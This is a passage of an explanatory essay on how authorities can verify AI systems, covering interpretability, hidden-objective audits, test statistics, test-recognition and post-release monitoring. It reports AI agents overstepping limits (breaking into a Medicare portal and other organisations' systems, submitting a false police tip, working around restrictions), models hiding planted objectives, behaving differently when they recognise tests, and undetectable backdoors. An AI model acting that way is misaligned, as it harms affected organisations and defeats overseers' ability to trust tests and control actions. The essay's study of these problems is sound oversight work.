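The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty on the total strength used, weighted by λ. Suppose a layer has only two units and x is (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. If its dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild x from that direction alone with a strength of 5. The second solution has a smaller penalty, so the autoencoder explains x with one feature instead of two.

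A researcher, or more often another language model, then labels the feature by reading the passages in which it was strongest and describing what they have in common. The label is only a hypothesis, because a feature labelled "refunds" might respond to any mention of money.

The last step is to test whether the feature has the effect its label suggests, by raising or lowering its strength while the model runs and observing the output. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Language models contain components called attention heads, which control how much each word draws on earlier ones.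 Features for detecting harm and for refusing were together reducing these heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. This is much better evidence than a label, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it.

The evidence also covers only one behaviour in one question format. To explain a whole reply, researchers have to trace how features in one layer activate features in the next. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that this took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since described, in *Circuits Updates*, an improved "lens" for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers, which works partly by discarding noisy readings.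 But researchers can't tell which concepts drove the reply just from a list of those present at some point in the network.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A harder question is whether these methods can reveal an objective that the auditor doesn't already suspect. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by building a model that had one. They first trained a language model on invented documents that described odd preferences in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such preference was for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit preferences that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. The objective of doing whatever reward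 models like therefore described its behaviour better than a list of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the training had worked. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. These methods can reinforce each other. For example, if an autoencoder feature responds to text about reward models, an auditor can search the training data for that topic. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

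The result gives only limited support for white-box access, although it is often cited as a case for it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the outcome doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The study also involved only four teams and one model. Finally, the training data contained documents describing the preferences that the model exploited, and there may be no such documents when an objective arises by accident.

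Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the exercise to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They used four different methods to train models with each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned from documents about the behaviour and others from sample conversations, and all had further training not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

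With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not examine the internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It dropped the chat format and had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, in which the model sometimes revealed what it had learned. Another black-box tool had the model write the user's next message. One model, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. With this tool the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

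White-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the auditor slightly worse, partly because it followed false leads from noisy tools. The auditor also sometimes failed to use evidence that the tools had found. In a model that secretly wrote code to pass specific tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

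How much a black-box audit can find depends on the kind of access the auditor has, so the failure of the team without weights in 2025 does not mean that such audits are hopeless. The best tools in *AuditBench* need an interface, often unavailable to customers, that lets the auditor write outside the normal chat format. A law that guaranteed auditors this interface might achieve more than one that gave them the weights, and it would expose fewer trade secrets.

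Another approach is to train a model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a second "honest" persona that has access to the model's internal states and is trained so that it cannot affect the model's normal behaviour. In a version of the 2025 audit built on Llama 3.3 70B, this persona detected the misconduct and identified which of the invented preferences the model was exploiting. When the same model reviewed its own answers without the persona, it never detected the misconduct.

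All of these behaviours were planted, and methods that find them may fail on behaviours that arise by themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models' replies to real user prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled it, as it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them a and b.

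Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI model to predict whether changes like this one would alter the behaviour. The model could read the conversation and, in some trials, use one of three tools that read the activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations or answered questions about them in plain English. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had been useful on planted behaviours. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a planted behaviour shows up in the activations as a concept that is out of place. Gemma's mistake came from something visible in the conversation, and the tools rarely stated that it had caused the mistake.

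Two features of this study limit how much it counts against interpretability. First, the predicting model could only read activations, not alter them as Goel and colleagues did, and tools that examine the weights might do better. Second, the researchers established the causes by editing prompts alone, at a cost of one or two dollars per behaviour. An authority with black-box access can do the same whenever it can think of an edit that isolates the suspected cause. It cannot easily do so when the suspected cause is something like the model's belief that it is being tested, which is where it would most want to look inside.

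Inspecting models' internals has had some successes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the misconduct rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to zero in existing tests because the model had become better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to understand the rest of the network to do this.

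Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of misconduct that has already occurred. Lindsey adds that inspecting models' internals is becoming more urgent because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so outsiders may learn less from what the models write.

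Inspecting a model's internals can help regulators investigate something the model has already done, because they can form hypotheses about the cause and test them. But nobody can yet inspect a leading model's internals and confirm that it has no prohibited objectives.

### What the complexity results prove

Some of the obstacles are mathematical. The 2017 proof that verifying simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete works by encoding logic puzzles as networks. For any puzzle of a certain kind, one can build a network that outputs 1 if its input solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Verifying that this network never outputs 1 means showing that the puzzle has no solution, and no known method does this quickly for every such puzzle.

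A breach is easier to prove than compliance, which matters to lawyers. Anyone who finds an input that makes the network break the rule can prove the breach by running the network once, but proving compliance requires ruling out every such input.

Tracing mechanisms runs into similar limits. A circuit is a part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many circuit-finding problems, including finding the smallest circuit, are intractable in the worst case, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

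More modest questions can be easy, however. If a network of 1,000 units shows a certain behaviour on a given input, switching the units off one by one in a fixed order must make the behaviour disappear at some step, because it is gone once every unit is off. The units still on just before that step form a circuit for the behaviour, and the circuit needs the next unit in the order. An auditor can find such a step in about ten tests by testing the network with half the units off, then repeating the process on the half of the sequence in which the behaviour must disappear. The resulting circuit may be far from the smallest, but it gives the auditor a unit that matters and a place to start.

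Both hardness results concern only the worst case. Training might produce networks with regularities that make verification much easier, but the theorems don't establish whether it does. A 2022 theorem about deliberate concealment is more worrying for enforcement. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant in some kinds of model a behaviour that no feasible inspection will detect.

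The tools in the study by Karvonen and colleagues failed to explain mistakes that could be explained by editing a few prompts, so worst-case complexity was not the cause of the failure.

### The Trivago case

Most systems that regulators deal with are much simpler than a leading language model. The OECD note describes "a spectrum of complexity", from decision trees that apply if-then rules to deep neural networks, and concludes that how much an authority can find out about an algorithm depends on where it falls on that spectrum. The note's main example is an Australian case about hotel prices.

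Trivago's website compares offers from different booking sites. The company's television advertisements promised that users could find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website displayed one offer, which it called the Top Position Offer, in large green type with white space around it. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission suspected that this offer was often not the cheapest.

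The commission's data scientists worked on the case throughout. They drafted the demands for information, and the commission used its compulsory powers to obtain the source code and the input and output data. The data scientists read the code line by line, which took considerable resources, and computed some simple statistics. From this they judged that there was a case, and the commission began proceedings in August 2018.

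Both sides hired experts to determine which inputs most influenced the algorithm's choice. The experts used different methods and reached different conclusions, which they tried to explain to the court with analogies. But they agreed that in about 66 per cent of listings, the Top Position Offer was not the cheapest available. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers and that the algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. Trivago appealed in March and lost in November. The fine was AUD 44.7 million.

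The case shows that an authority can act even when a company's algorithm is complicated. The commission needed access and expertise, and it had both. But the decisive fact about consumers' losses came from comparing outputs with prices, and the dispute about how the algorithm worked remained unresolved.

How far the Trivago case applies to a leading language model depends mostly on the rule. A claim about the cheapest offer can be checked against the other offers on the page, so a court can count how often the algorithm got it wrong. The rule that the shop's model must not misstate the stock can also be checked against a correct answer, even if the model has a trillion weights, but the rule against deceiving buyers cannot. A language model also differs in its code, which is much the same whether the model is honest or not, while the data scientists learned a good deal from Trivago's code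 about how the website chose its offers.

The range of a system's uses also affects how much an audit can establish. Cathy O'Neil (2023), in *Auditing as policy*, a note to the OECD, writes that her firm's audits work well for a narrow system such as a hiring algorithm, but that nobody can audit ChatGPT comprehensively. She recommends choosing specific pairs of a group and a harm, such as teenagers and eating disorders, and dealing with them one at a time. Such an audit can establish quite a lot about each pair, but it will miss harms that nobody listed.

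### Explanations from an interested party

A regulator might avoid this work by requiring the company to explain its system's decisions. Many methods produce such explanations after the fact for any model, often by scoring how much each input contributed. These explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for a bug. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that they fail when the party giving them has an interest in the result, such as a bank that has refused a loan and expects a complaint.

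The bank can choose its explanation without lying, because a complicated model's decision can be divided among its inputs in several respectable ways, none of them uniquely correct. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same decision by the same model and got different answers about which inputs mattered most. The experts in the Trivago case had the same problem, even though each side had its own expert to challenge the other's.

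A single method can also give different results, depending on the comparison its user chooses. Suppose a bank's score gives one point for every thousand euros of income and deducts 10 points for living in a certain postcode. An applicant from that postcode earns 20,000 euros. A common method, SHAP, compares each input with its average in a reference group. If the group is all applicants, with an average income of 40,000 euros and a tenth of them living in the postcode, income contributes −20 points and the postcode −9. If the group is applicants from the same postcode, with an average income of 25,000 euros, income contributes −5 points and the postcode nothing. Both calculations are correct, but a bank worried about a discrimination claim will prefer the second.

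Language models can also explain their own replies in fluent English, but these explanations are no safer to rely on. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, using causes that experiments had supported. The explanations helped a weak outside model predict what the trained models would do, but misled a strong one because they made confident, specific claims that were often false.

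Bordt and colleagues recommend examining the decisions directly instead of the explanations. In the bank's case, an examiner with black-box access can submit the same application with a different postcode and see whether the score changes. The 10-point difference appears no matter which reference group the bank prefers.

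## What a passed test before release proves

Before releasing a model, a developer may run thousands of tests, each checking one thing the model does. For example, a test of a bank's model might swap the postcode in a loan application. Passing every test is evidence of compliance, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests there were and how closely they resemble real use.

### The rule of three

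Suppose a model breaks a rule in a fraction p of its uses. Its chance of passing one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of passing 1,000 tests is about 1 in 23,000, so passing them all is strong evidence that the model breaks the rule in less than 1 per cent of its uses.

By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline rate solves

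(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

and is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing programs trained by reinforcement learning, applies the same reasoning at 90 per cent confidence. It calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent. With one failure the tester needs 77 runs, and with two failures 105.

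By this rule, 10,000 clean tests still allow a failure rate of up to 0.03 per cent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could fail up to 30,000 times. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since 30,000 false claims about sofas do far less harm than 30,000 sets of usable instructions for making a weapon.

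To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of use. If each reply cost a tenth of a cent, the tests would cost $300,000, which a leading developer could afford. Finding 300 million independent tests that resemble real use and judging the answers correctly would be much harder.

### What the rule assumes

Tests are not independent if they repeat each other. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave two models 370 harmful requests, repeating each one five times in the same wording, with the models' randomness set to a minimum. The wording of the answers often varied, but no request got a safe answer and then an unsafe one on a repeat. So if a developer's 10,000 tests are 100 questions asked 100 times each, they may be worth little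 more than 100 tests. The limit on the failure rate would then be 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

The tests must also be a fair sample of real use. Suppose 1 per cent of the conversations with the shop's customer-service model are in a language that the tests leave out, and the model misstates the stock in a tenth of those. These errors would affect 0.1 per cent of all conversations, or 100,000 a day at the same level of use, and more tests in the other languages would not reveal them. Some users also try to obtain forbidden answers, so a failure that is rare in a random sample may be common in their conversations.

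Finally, developers have to detect the failures. They usually use another model as the judge, and the choice of judge can matter a great deal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 0.11 per cent of the time according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to another. If a judge misses nine failures in ten and finds none in 10,000 tests, the model could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, ten times the rule of three's figure.

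### Rewording the same request

Safety tests often use only one wording for each request. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) examined how much the result depends on that wording. They chose 160 requests, ten from each of 16 categories, from AIR-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) that contains 5,694 dangerous requests drawn from regulations and company policies. They then used software to produce 20 versions of each, varying the formatting and the introductory sentence but not the request itself.

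Eleven openly available models, which the paper puts at 7 to 70 billion weights, answered every version, giving 35,200 answers in total. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between the best and worst wordings, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20 per cent. On 160 requests, a change of 5 points equals eight refusals turning into full answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused a request for methods of suicide in one wording and answered it in another. If an authority set a pass mark within Mixtral's range, whether Mixtral passed would depend on the wording.

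Some of this variation may be chance, since each model answered each version only once. Stanovsky and colleagues checked for this by comparing the results in pairs, and in the median case 11 of 45 pairs differed significantly, where chance alone would produce about two. The models are also old and mostly small. They were released between December 2023 and April 2025, and Mixtral, which had the widest range, was the oldest.

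Zhou and colleagues tested somewhat stronger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these too are well behind the leading models of December 2026. They wrote their 370 requests in five ways, including a paraphrase and a translation. Average rates of unsafe answers changed little, and no rewording was the most dangerous for every model. But depending on the model, between 5 and 13 per cent of all requests drew a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9 per cent of requests in the standard wording and to 27.8 per cent in at least one of the five. An average can therefore look stable even when the requests that draw unsafe answers change with the wording.

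Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Of 250 such requests, the models answered 6 to 18 per cent in the standard wording but refused them in at least one other. This suggests that the models are generally inconsistent, not that the standard wording just happens to be the safest.

Safety scores also depend on the format of the questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied leading models as of February 2026 and found that switching the same questions between multiple choice and free answers changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods, and not to a change in the models' safety.

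The experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues shows that testing a model with one wording of a benchmark is not enough. They also conclude that benchmarks are a poor guide to behaviour after release and that approval based on them will certify unsafe systems. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it compares wordings with each other and does not measure real use. Testers can find more failures by using several wordings. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a single wording revealed on average about 53 per cent of the requests that failed in at least one of five wordings, and three wordings revealed about 85 per cent.

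### The crash-test comparison

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators are mistaken to want benchmarks to work like crash tests for cars. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers can infer this because they have a theory of what matters in a crash, such as the car's speed and construction, so one test covers many possible crashes. There is no such theory for ranking inputs to a language model from mild to severe. A model that refuses a request in one wording may grant it in another that looks no harder to refuse.

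This argument is right about speed but overstates what crash tests prove, because regulators cannot work out from physics which crashes to test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Most cars by then did well in the institute's older frontal test, but only three of the first 11 in the new test were rated "good" or "acceptable". Doing well in the older test had not shown that a car was safe in a different kind of frontal crash.

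Regulators also approve products without a full theory of how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand its mechanism. Trials can support approval in such cases because the trial patients resemble the patients who will take the drug, and that resemblance matters much more when there is no theory to rely on.

Tests of language models can support some generalisation in this way. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 12 to 28 per cent of requests drew an unsafe answer to at least one of the five wordings, depending on the model. If the answers to the different wordings had been unrelated, the figures would have been 26 to 58 per cent. A model that refuses a request in one wording is therefore more likely to refuse it in another. This is useful evidence, but it supports a much weaker inference than engineers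 can make about a slower crash.

### When a model recognises the test

A model's behaviour can depend on whether its input looks like a test, whereas a patient's liver works the same way inside a drug trial as outside it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars did something similar, detecting emissions tests and reducing emissions only then. Engineers had written that software, but a trained model can come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

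The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chinese models can also recognise tests, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

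Suppose that the same 96 per cent applied to 10,000 clean tests and that suspicion of a test changed the model's behaviour. Only 400 of the tests would then show how the model behaves without that suspicion. The rule of three would put the limit on the failure rate at 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, which is 750,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. Even that limit is optimistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

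The calculation matters only if recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Recognition did affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often once researchers had partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative LessWrong forum post by peralice (2026), describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions added that the task measured the agent's behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

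OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood what the tester wants, so its score can be too low as well as too high.

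Developers could help by reporting how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic's audit found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse. Without that information, an authority does not know in which direction to correct the test results.

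### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A test result applies to the system tested, which may differ, sometimes deliberately, from the one people use. In 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Switching the safeguards off is a sensible way to find out what a model might do if they failed, but it does not measure how often the product fails with them on.

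The reverse happens when a model passes only because of a filter. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) updates the benchmark that Stanovsky and colleagues used, and tests 14 models on 2,680 prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores measure the model and filter together, so they don't show how either model would answer if a prompt got past the filter, or if a customer used the model with a different one.

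Other software around the model can also affect its safety. Many products use a scaffold, a program that breaks up a task and passes the pieces to one or more copies of a model. Gringras found that two common scaffolds hardly changed average safety scores, while a third lowered them by 7.3 points. The third scaffold's effect varied widely between models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also finds that the same model can be much safer in one product than in another. A developer therefore cannot test the bare model once and apply the result to every product built on it.

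Updates create the same difficulty over time. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Anthropic's earlier models. Even versions with close numbers can behave differently. On the task that peralice used, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut much less often than Fable 5.1, even without the added sentence.

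An authority can check part of this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and the company can disclose the fingerprint without disclosing the weights. If the authority records it during the test, an inspector can later compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers. But the inspector needs access to those servers, because a customer sees only the model's replies.

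The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so the company could change the filter or the model's standing instructions and the fingerprint would still match. But developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the behaviour stays nearly the same. A rule on retesting would have to specify which changes require a new test, and a developer who adjusts a filter every week could not repeat months of tests each time.

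### Proof of danger, and safety cases

Tests can prove danger more easily than safety, because one failure is enough to prove a breach. In 1937 an American company cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts that a laboratory identified the poison once somebody tested for toxicity. A toxicity test before sale would have kept the drug off the market, though passing it would not have shown that the drug was safe in every other way.

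Tests of AI systems have had similar success in finding problems. A British government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says there was still some way round the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. Tests can also measure improvement. The announcement says the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

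Developers sometimes discount a failure because the model seemed to believe that the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against this. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Such a failure shows an authority that the system is capable of the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

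Developers can combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to prepare one. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for AI, based on how American regulators certify aircraft. The regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that ensuring the list is complete and the experiments are reliable would be major challenges.

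A safety case for the shop's model could use the program that compares its claims about stock with the warehouse records. Suppose 10,000 tests without an error show that the model misstates the stock in at most 0.03 per cent of replies, and separate tests show that the program misses at most one false claim in 100. Then at most 3 false claims per million replies would get past the program, or 300 a day, compared with 30,000 without it.

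This multiplication works only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the model misstates the stock because the warehouse file is out of date, a program that reads the same file will miss every such error. A reviewer should therefore look for causes that could defeat several parts of a safety case at once. One such cause is the model recognizing that it is being tested, which could make its results on many different tests look better. A refund limit in the payment software would work whether or not the model recognized a test.

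Safety cases can also go wrong because the people who write them want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers and become largely a paperwork exercise, because those involved assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

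## What monitoring after release can catch

Evidence from use helps only if somebody collects it and acts on it. The Nimrod's years in service had produced warnings as well as false confidence. In 2004, two years before the fire, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave's review concluded that this should have been a wake-up call.

Enforcement after release works only if a log or a witness records the breach and somebody then notices it, reports it to an authority, traces it to a particular system, and establishes what caused it and who is responsible. Suppose a shop's customer-service model tells a buyer that a sofa is the last in stock when it isn't. The shop may delete its transcripts after a month. The buyer believes the claim and has no reason to complain, and an employee who spots it may prefer not to tell the regulator. If the shop uses two suppliers' models, it may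 not know which one replied. The cause could be the stock file, the shop's instructions to push sales, or the model's training, and a different party would be responsible in each case.

If each of the five links holds in 80 per cent of the cases that reach it, only about 33 per cent of breaches (0.8<sup>5</sup>) end with an authority knowing what happened and whom to pursue.

Opacity makes every part of monitoring after release harder. Engineers who understand a program know which steps to log, while an opaque model's logs usually record its inputs, its outputs and any reasoning it wrote down, but not how it produced the outputs. A false answer reads as fluently as a true one, so people notice the error only if they check the facts. A company may be unsure whether an odd output was a breach worth reporting. Investigators can seldom tell from a sentence which model wrote it, and finding the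 cause of an output requires methods that interpretability researchers have only partly developed.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Companies with millions of users can't read every conversation, so they flag suspicious ones with automatic monitors, which are often other models. When harm is rare, most of the alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose 100 of 10 million interactions are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would catch 95 harmful interactions and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

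| | Interactions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 95 of about 10,100 alarms are real, which is under 1 per cent. In general, if r is the rate of harm, s the share of harmful interactions that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

rs / (rs + f(1 − r))

Catching every harmful interaction would raise the share of flagged interactions that are harmful only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 9 per cent.

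Such a monitor is still very useful. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking all of them takes about 840 hours, or roughly nine hours for each real case. A reviewer who read interactions at random would need more than 8,000 hours to find one. Nine hours is well worth spending to catch someone who is building a weapon, but few shops would spend that long to catch a false claim about a sofa. The workload also grows with use. At 100 million interactions a day, checking the same monitor's alarms would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

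Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search for even rarer events, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests that were meant to have no internet access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

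Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Reviewing these at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 380 working years, so the company had Claude do it. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the search catches most incidents. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time, so the result cannot rule out a catch rate of about half at the 95 per cent confidence level. The four were also not a random sample. They all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and earlier searches had already found them, so they may have been easier to find than any that remain.

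### The Medicare breach and the police tip

Two other incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to notice and report a problem. Both happened during the developers' own testing or internal use, so the companies held the records and knew whose model was involved. That is often not the case when a customer uses a released product.

The first took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On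 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time before 12 August. Shortening the delay after that date required faster disclosure, perhaps under a legal deadline.

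During those 29 days, people inside the company knew something the Australian government did not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking compliance through whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, partly because neither needs new technology. The paper cautions that it is unclear how well either would work, since that depends on how many people are in on a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

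According to OpenAI's email, the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. These details don't explain why an agent with a research task started hacking.

The second incident began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked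 as spam and never forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

Both the company and the site had a record of this event. The spam label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask where it came from. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the police would probably never have connected the tip to an AI model.

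Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. It attributes most of the behaviours it covers to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes a pattern but does not identify what in the training produced it, although the company says it is changing its training to reduce this behaviour. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's statement that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

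### The Hugging Face break-in

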